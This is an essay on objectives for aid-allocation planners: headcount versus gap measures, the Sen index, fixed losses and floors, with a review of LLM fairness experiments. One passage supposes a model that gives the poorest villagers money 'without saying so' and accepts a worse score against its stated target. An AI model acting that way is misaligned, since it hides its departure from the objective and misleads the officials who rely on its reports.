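| *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025) | Give out tasks one at a time | Success per unit of cost, and equality in the number of tasks |
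| *FairFund-Bench* (July 2026) | Rate or rank requests for aid, or split $10,000 among them | Differences by race, gender and the cause of the need |
| *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026) | Judge its own share of a treasure | Agreement with human answers |

None of these tasks has a poverty line or measures how many people are above one. The prediction that a language model will practise triage when given a headcount target is therefore an inference from the target itself, and it has not been observed in these experiments. The rate planner in the 34-country study did have such a target, but it was not a language model.

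The experiments are still useful because they show some of what language models do when nobody gives them a poverty score. An agency that simply asks a model to share out its budget fairly would be relying on this behavior.

### High returns or equal shares

In the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* experiment (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as a planner for 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of very different ability. The planner receives a series of mathematics problems or factual questions and chooses a recipient for each. If the recipient fails, the planner can pass the task to another. Each task represents a chance to work, so a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it gets. The researchers built 63 series of 50 tasks each, choosing tasks so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a series.

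The score is the return (successes divided by costs) multiplied by a measure of equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient). The equality measure is 1 if every recipient gets the same number of tasks and close to 0 if one gets them all. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and several simple rules.

| Planner | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
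| Rule: one of those with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency, sacrificing equality for total output. The models did share out tasks less equally than chance would, since even the most equal reached only 0.637. But none achieved much more than half the return of the rule that favours high performers, and 15 of the 20 scored below random choice. These results seem to reflect poor planning at least as much as a settled preference for output. The models could see only the last three rounds of their own history, which may have made it hard to keep track of who was good at what. They also all date from 2025 or earlier, and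 developers have since released far more capable ones.

Insofar as the models neglected the weak recipients, they did so because help achieved more elsewhere, which is also why a gap planner would neglect them. The models could not have been favoring people close to a line, as a headcount planner does, because there was no line.

### Why people need help, and how much they lack

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is closer to a real aid decision. It uses 75 template appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real fundraising campaigns. Each came with one of five explanations for the need, from a layoff to a drinking problem, and with names that suggest the person's race and gender, making 600 distinct appeals. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of them, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

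When the appeals in a group differed only in the names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, the average difference by race rose from $36 to $121. The cause of the need mattered several times to about ten times as much as race or gender. Like people in surveys on welfare, the models gave more to people whose trouble had an outside cause than to people who seemed to have caused it themselves.

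None of the poverty scores takes the cause into account. An agency that wants to use one would have to tell the model to ignore the cause, then check that it did.

Equal splitting is also far from what a headcount planner would do. Suppose five people each need $5,000 to avoid eviction. Splitting $10,000 equally gives them $2,000 each and prevents no evictions, while a headcount planner would give two of them the full $5,000 and prevent two. Lukk's experiment doesn't show which allocation a model would choose, because it varied why people needed help, not how much they needed.

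The third experiment puts the model in the position of a recipient. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, gave each item a value, and asked whether the model's share was acceptable or it would like to swap. They compared the answers with those of 150 people to the same questions. The models agreed with individual people between 55 and 67 percent of the time, which is low for questions with two possible answers. The three most advanced reasoning models did no better than the smallest model, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of them, reached 61 percent.

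The models were stricter than people about fairness. They were much more likely to approve of a division when nobody would prefer someone else's share, and less tolerant of divisions that only came close. But they almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate and leave themselves worse off, which people sometimes did. It isn't clear how much of this would apply to a planner, which has no share of its own. Han and colleagues cite several other studies that put language models in the planner's role.

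### Small changes in the question

In all three experiments, details unrelated to anyone's need changed the models' answers. Shi and colleagues found that models shared tasks less equally when they had to keep their answers short. When the prompt added threats or temptations, the models shared tasks more equally but with lower returns. In Lukk's tests, models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but disadvantaged some of these groups when they ranked appeals side by side. Han and colleagues found that models reasoned differently about a share when asked whether it was acceptable than when asked whether they wanted to swap.

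A test of the triage prediction would therefore need several versions of the same question. The village of ten would suit this, because the best plan under each score is already known. A tester could give a model the villagers' incomes and the budget of 75, and tell it to minimise the number of people below the line. In other versions, the tester could tell it to minimise the sum of squared shortfalls, or simply to do the most good.

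Current models should be able to do the arithmetic easily, so the interesting result would be how they respond to the headcount target. A model might carry out the headcount plan without comment, carry it out but warn that the two poorest villagers get nothing, or give them something without saying so and accept a worse score. The second response would be the most useful to an official who hadn't thought about what the target implies.

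Such a test would cover only a model that is given its target in a prompt. The derivation would apply more directly to a model that developers rewarded during training for each person it lifted over the line, because training would favour whatever raised the count. How closely the model followed the ideal headcount plan would still depend on how well the training worked.

### A planner that learns from people's choices

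So far, someone has always had to write down the planner's score. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a planner for humanitarian aid that would learn what to value from people around the world. Nowak argues that shrinking budgets will lead aid agencies to leave more of the ranking of households to software. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025. One danger he sees is that a machine will rate helping the most vulnerable as not cost-effective. A headcount planner often produces that result.

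The system would learn from a study called Allot, in which participants work through 27 dilemmas about who should get aid when there isn't enough for everyone. The model describes their choices with seven ethical criteria. It keeps eight sets of weights on these criteria and mixes them according to information about each participant, because a single average could produce a rule that nobody holds. A second part of the system converts ordinary information about a household into the same seven criteria. The planner then uses the budget to build a queue of households for a person to review.

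Nowak has not yet trained the model on real answers. He tested it on a synthetic population of 5.6 million sessions, whose hidden preferences he had written down in advance. The model passed all 16 checks he had specified, although he describes two of them as weaker than their titles suggest. It recovered the exact order of importance of the seven criteria, and the planner achieved 99.4 percent of what an ideal planner would.

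These results show that the method can find preferences that have the form it expects. Real people may not weigh criteria so neatly, and there will be far fewer of them. Nowak also compared the system's scores with a standard measure of food consumption in four real household surveys. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.80 in three of them and 0.29 in the fourth, which had no recorded incomes. But he acknowledges that some of this agreement is built in, because food consumption is one of the inputs to the score.

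The planner isn't allowed to reject anyone on its own, and a person can overrule it and set the weights. These rules protect against some mistakes, but if the money runs out before the end of the queue, the remaining households get nothing, much as if the system had rejected them. The seven criteria and their weights determine which households those are. Nowak is keeping the criteria secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing future participants. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the queue would start with the families nearest to having enough or with those furthest from it.

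## Can one objective reward crossing the line and still protect the worst off?

A score can do both if it rewards each crossing and also rewards reducing the deepest shortfalls. In the village of ten, a planner using this score can bring three people up to the line instead of four, and use the money it saves to raise the lowest income from 20 to 50.

### When crossing a line matters

Counting crossings makes most sense when something changes abruptly at the line. Half a course of tuberculosis drugs may leave a patient ill and make the bacteria resistant. A clinic with enough drugs for ten full courses should therefore treat ten patients fully instead of twenty halfway.

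The line can also mark a social threshold. Adam Smith wrote in the eighteenth century that a respectable day-labourer in most of Europe "would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt". Fields and Bourguignon use this to argue for a jump in the loss function. Someone a penny short of the shirt's price suffers the whole shame, and one more penny removes it. *Poverty, Inequality and Redistribution Under Lexicographic Social Welfare* describes a similar 1988 model by the economists Lewis and Ulph, in which people gain "inclusion" in society by buying a basket of goods that costs at least z. Anyone who can't afford the basket loses a fixed amount of welfare.

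A poverty trap is another kind of jump. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations*, model groups whose average wealth depends on how many of their members a university admitted in the previous generation. If the university favours wealthier applicants, a group can have two stable levels of wealth with a tipping point between them. A group below the tipping point drifts back down after a single small payment, but one large payment can carry it past that point, and its wealth then rises without further help. Acharya and colleagues find that the large payment is often cheaper in the long run than a series of smaller ones, unless the planner cares little about the future. Their model is simplified and uses no data on real families.

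These arguments support a line only at the point where the jump occurs. The price of the shirt varies by place, so a single international poverty line is unlikely to match it everywhere. A labourer without a shirt is still worse off if he is also hungry. A jump is a good reason to give extra credit for crossings, but a bare headcount gives no credit for anything else.

### Four axioms that lead to a headcount

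Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, ask which general principles would make a planner rank outcomes by the number of people who have enough. They prove that four axioms do so, and that no other kind of ranking satisfies all four:

1. **Weak order.** The planner can compare any two outcomes, and its comparisons are consistent with one another.
2. **Symmetry.** It doesn't matter which person has which income.
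3. **Separability.** When the planner compares two outcomes, people whose incomes are the same in both make no difference.
4. **Sufficientarian judgment.** Suppose everyone has the same income, and a change to Alice's income makes society worse off. No change to another person's income can then improve matters.

Chambers and Ye regard the fourth axiom as strongly egalitarian. In their example, Alice and Bob have 5 each. If society is worse off when Alice falls to 0, then raising Bob from 5 to 7 can't count as an improvement.

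Surprisingly, such a principle leads to a headcount. Suppose the planner recognised three grades of income: good, fair and bad. Alice and Bob both start at fair. Alice falls to bad, which makes society worse off, so under the fourth axiom raising Bob to good is no improvement. But separability requires a rise from fair to good to count as an improvement whatever Alice has. The planner can't satisfy both axioms with three grades, so it can recognise at most two, enough and not enough, and can only count the people in each.

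The headcount obeys the fourth axiom but does little to protect Alice. Suppose the line is 100 and everyone has 80. If Alice falls to 20, the headcount doesn't change, so the axiom doesn't apply. If Bob then rises to 100, the score improves, even though Alice has lost three times as much as Bob has gained.

The axiom also rules out rankings that would protect her, such as leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and looks at the next worst off only to break a tie. Leximin violates the axiom because it still counts a gain for Bob as a small improvement when Alice's income is fixed.

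Chambers and Ye also consider a weaker axiom, under which Bob's gain may improve matters but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. Leximin satisfies this axiom and the other three, however many grades of income the planner recognises. The headcount is leximin with only two grades. When every income is its own grade, leximin gives the levelling plan in the village. So whether a planner counts heads or helps the poorest first can depend on whether Bob's gain counts for nothing or for very little.

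Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, object that the fourth axiom has no special connection with having enough. A planner could satisfy all four axioms by counting people whose wealth is below a cap. Chambers and Ye rule that out with a fifth axiom, that higher incomes never make society worse off. Basili and colleagues also note that some philosophers who believe everyone should have enough, such as Robert Huseby, reject simply counting the people above the line as a guide to policy.

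### The Sen index

Amartya Sen's 1976 index combines the number of poor people, the depth of their poverty and the inequality among them:

S = H × [I + (1 − I) × G]

H is the share of the population that is poor, and I is the average shortfall of the poor as a share of the line. G is the Gini coefficient of their incomes, which is zero when all the poor have the same income and rises with inequality.

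Bourguignon and Fields show with an example that this index can favour splitting the budget between the poorest people and those just below the line. In a population of 100, ten people are below a poverty line of $20. One has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10, exactly enough to bring two people to the line.

| Plan | Incomes of the ten afterwards | Sen index |
|---|---|---|
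| No help | 0.10, eight at 10, 19.90 | 0.0589 |
| Poorest first | Nine at 10.02, 19.90 | 0.0494 |
| Nearest the line first | 0.10, seven at 10, two at 20 | 0.0493 |
| Mixed | Nine at 10.01, one at 20 | 0.0450 |

The mixed plan spends 10 cents on the person nearest the line and the other $10 on the poorest. The gap index, H × I, is about 0.045 under all three plans because each spends the whole budget filling shortfalls. The plans differ only in how much inequality they leave among the poor. The mixed plan leaves nine poor people with identical incomes, so inequality adds nothing to the gap index.

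A mixed plan also does better on the Sen index in the village than either the levelling plan or the headcount plan. The index is 0.180 under the levelling plan and 0.150 under the headcount plan. It falls to 0.147 if the planner brings the three people nearest the line up to it and raises the two poorest to 50.

But the index doesn't reliably protect the worst off. Bourguignon and Fields show that it can favour either pure plan, depending on the budget and how incomes are distributed. When the incomes of the poor are spread evenly between zero and the line, a planner using the index spends all of a small budget on the people just below the line.

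The Sen index can fall even when the poorest person loses money. Esposito and Lambert's *A fourth ‘I’ of poverty* gives an example in which a poor person gives money to someone less poor, who crosses the line as a result, and the index falls. In the village, the index falls from 0.306 to 0.291 if the person at 20 gives 5 to the person at 95. Sen's transfer condition requires measured poverty to rise in this case.

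### A fixed loss for being poor

Fields and Bourguignon proposed a simpler mixture in 1997. Each person below the line adds a loss for the depth of their shortfall, plus a fixed loss for being poor at all. Call the fixed loss J. With squared shortfalls, the loss for a person at level x is

L(x) = J + (z − x)² below the line, and 0 at or above it.

If J is zero, the objective is the squared gap. If J is very large, the planner brings as many people to the line as it can and uses the squared gap only to choose between plans that bring the same number of people there.

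In the village, the headcount plan leaves two people poor and a sum of squared shortfalls of 10,000. The levelling plan leaves six people poor and a sum of 4,200. The two plans tie when J is 1,450:

10,000 + 2 × 1,450 = 4,200 + 6 × 1,450 = 12,900

A mixed plan does better than both. Bringing the three people nearest the line up to it costs 35, and the remaining 40 raises the two poorest to 50 each. The plan's total loss is 6,600 + 3 × 1,450 = 10,950.

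The next table shows the best plan for every value of J.

| People brought to the line | Incomes of the six afterwards | Sum of squared shortfalls | Best when J is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20, 40, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 10,000 | above 3,400 |
| 3 | 50, 50, 60, 100, 100, 100 | 6,600 | 1,400 to 3,400 |
| 2 | 60, 60, 60, 80, 100, 100 | 5,200 | 667 to 1,400 |
| 1 | 63.3, 63.3, 63.3, 80, 90, 100 | 4,533 | 333 to 667 |
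| 0 | 65, 65, 65, 80, 90, 95 | 4,200 | below 333 |

With each row down the table, the planner gives up one more crossing. Giving up the first raises the lowest income by 30, but giving up the last raises it by less than 2.

Fields and Bourguignon prove that a score can favour a mixed plan only if it has a jump at the line. Their proof covers scores that add up individual losses and under which a unit of money does more good the poorer the recipient is. Without the jump, the last unit of money that brings someone to the line would do more good for a recipient who is still below it, so the planner would always move it there.

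The fixed loss also has awkward effects. When the planner brings three people to the line, the person at 60 gets nothing, while both poorer and richer people get help. A larger budget can also hurt the poorest. With J at 1,450 and a budget of 72, the planner brings two people to the line and raises the two poorest to 58.5. With a budget of 75, bringing the person at 80 to the line becomes worthwhile too, and the two poorest end up at only 50. The measure therefore fails the weak equity test.

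A small budget may not reach the poorest. With J at 1,450 and a budget of 15, the planner spends everything on the people at 90 and 95. *Poverty, Inequality and Redistribution Under Lexicographic Social Welfare* describes this as a serious defect and cites Martin Ravallion's argument that anyone who thinks the poorest should always come first must reject jumps.

### How large should the fixed loss be?

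Fields and Bourguignon leave the size of J to whoever uses the measure. Esposito and Lambert suggest thinking about it by asking when it would be acceptable to take money from a poorer person to lift a less poor one over the line. The planner can't make such transfers, but the answers show what a given J implies.

Suppose the giver is d below the line and the receiver is r below it. A transfer of r brings the receiver to the line and leaves the giver d + r short. The sum of squared shortfalls rises by

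(d + r)² − d² − r² = 2dr.

The measure counts the transfer as progress if J is greater than 2dr. When the person at 20 gives 5 to the person at 95, 2dr is 2 × 80 × 5 = 800, so a planner with a J of 1,450 would approve the transfer. A planner with a J of 700 would still use its budget of 75 to bring two people to the line, but it wouldn't take anything from the poorest villager to lift someone else.

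To rule out every transfer of this kind in the village, J would have to be below 100, because the person at 90 could give 5 to the person at 95. A J that small doesn't change how the planner spends a budget of 75. A J of 10,000, the squared shortfall of someone with no income, is large enough to make every such transfer count as progress.

Raising the power can leave the poorest with less protection when the score includes a fixed loss. Esposito and Lambert measure shortfalls as shares of the line, which turns a fixed loss J of 1,450 into 0.145. The shortfall shares are below 1 for anyone with some income, so a high power shrinks them towards zero and the score then consists mostly of the fixed loss. If the power rises from 2 to 10 and the fixed loss stays at 0.145, the planner in the village goes back to the headcount plan and gives the two poorest nothing.

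### Averaging over many lines

Someone may believe that a jump exists without knowing where it is. If they count the people below each possible line and average the counts, they get the gap index.

A person with income y is poor under every line above y. If the possible lines are spread evenly from zero to the official line z, this person is poor under a share (z − y)/z of them, which is also their shortfall as a share of z. The person with income 20 is below 80 percent of the lines, and the person with income 95 is below 5 percent. Averaging these shares over all ten villagers gives the gap index, 0.215. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* uses the same relationship when it draws total shortfalls as the area under a curve of the headcount at each line.

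The squared gap gives more weight to lower lines. If a line at u has a weight of 2(z − u), a person with income y contributes

∫ 2(z − u) du, from u = y to u = z, which equals (z − y)².

Under these weights, being below a line of 20 counts eight times as much as being below a line of 90, because the first line is 80 below the official line and the second is 10 below it.

All the additive scores discussed so far are therefore weighted combinations of headcounts at different lines. The ordinary headcount puts all the weight on z. The 1997 measure spreads some weight over the lines below z, as the squared gap does, and adds extra weight at z. With J at 1,450, this extra weight is about 13 percent of the total. Chambers and Ye remark similarly that a planner maximising the expected number of people above a random line could reproduce any additive ranking in which more income is never worse, by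 varying the probability of each line.

Uncertainty about where the true threshold lies weakens the case for using the headcount, even for those who care only about how many people cross it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and z, a plan that minimises the expected number of people below it also minimises the gap. If lower thresholds are more likely, the planner should start with the poorest.

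### What each option costs in crossings

An agency could combine the two aims in several ways. The next table shows how each would spend 75 in the village.

| Rule | People brought to the line | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount alone | 4 | 20 |
| Floor of 50 first, then crossings | 3 | 50 |
| Floor of 60 first, then crossings | 2 | 60 |
| Two lines, 50 and 100, counted equally | 3 | 50 |
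| Squared gap | 0 | 65 |
| Gap, with ties broken by crossings | 4 | 20 |
| Gap, with ties broken by the squared gap | 0 | 65 |

A guaranteed floor is probably the easiest of these to explain. The planner first raises everyone to a minimum income, then spends the rest on bringing people up to the line. An official only has to choose an amount of money, whereas J is in units of squared income. *Poverty, Inequality and Redistribution Under Lexicographic Social Welfare* proposes a rule of this type, although its first target is a level of inequality instead of a minimum income. The planner helps the poorest until it meets that target, and only then may it help people near the line. Anthony Atkinson had suggested the opposite order, minimising poverty first and considering inequality only to break ties. If the planner measures poverty by the headcount, his order again helps the people nearest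 the line first.

A low floor can be very cheap. Take again the population in which the incomes of the poor run evenly from zero to the line. Combining Bourguignon and Fields's formulas for the two ends gives

(floor as a share of the line)² + (share of the poor brought to the line)² = f,

where f is the fraction of the total shortfall that the budget covers. The formula holds as long as the floor is no higher than the income at which crossings begin. With a quarter of the shortfall covered, the trade-off is:

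| Floor, as a share of the line | Share of the poor brought to the line |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% |

A floor at a tenth of the line lowers crossings by only one percentage point, because few people are below it and none of them needs much to reach it. Each further rise in the floor lowers crossings by more than the one before. If the budget can't pay for the floor, the planner spends everything on raising the lowest incomes to a common level, and nobody crosses the line. When incomes are estimated, the planner can't guarantee a floor for every individual, but it can limit the chance that people with given characteristics are below it.

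Several lines protect the poorest less reliably than a floor does. With lines at 50 and 100 and a budget of 75, the planner chooses the same plan as it would with a floor of 50. With a budget of 45, it makes the four cheapest crossings, raising three people to 100 and one person from 40 to 50, and the person at 20 gets nothing. The planner would use this budget to bring the two poorest to 50 only if the lower line counted more than twice as much as the upper one. Basili and colleagues describe several philosophers' proposals for multiple thresholds, some of which give lower thresholds more priority, as this example requires.

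A severity weight protects the poorest even when the budget is small, but in the village it eliminates all four crossings. The agency can recover some of them by adding a fixed loss, but this has the drawbacks described above.

An agency could instead set an explicit tie-break, since every plan in the table for J leaves the same gap. The planner would have to minimise the gap first, then meet a floor of 50, and then maximise crossings. In the village, this would bring three people to the line. Exact ties are rare when incomes are estimated, so the agency would have to let the planner accept a slightly larger gap.

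### Every weight is a value judgement

Someone has to choose the floor, the lower line, the power or the size of J, and income data cannot settle these choices. An official may prefer the headcount because it seems to avoid these decisions.

But the headcount is a value judgement too. Because it counts only crossings of the line, it gives no value to raising someone from 20 to 95 and full value to raising someone from 95 to 100. Few people would defend those values if an agency stated them alongside the formula.

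Even assumptions that look technical can carry such judgements. Sen assumed that when all the poor have the same income, poverty should equal H × I. Under the squared gap, it would equal H × I². Both rise with the number of poor people and their average shortfall, and both are zero when nobody is poor. Yet Bourguignon and Fields say Sen's assumption is why his index favours mixed plans, and they call it "more than just a normalization axiom".

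Agencies can at least make the choice openly. Basili and colleagues complain that writers on sufficiency seldom explain who should set the threshold. They show that if each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, some voting rules give nobody a reason to misstate their view. Simple majority with an odd number of voters is one such rule. For a single number such as an income floor, it selects the median proposal. If five officials want floors of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 65, the result is 50, and the official who wants 65 can't raise it by asking for 90.
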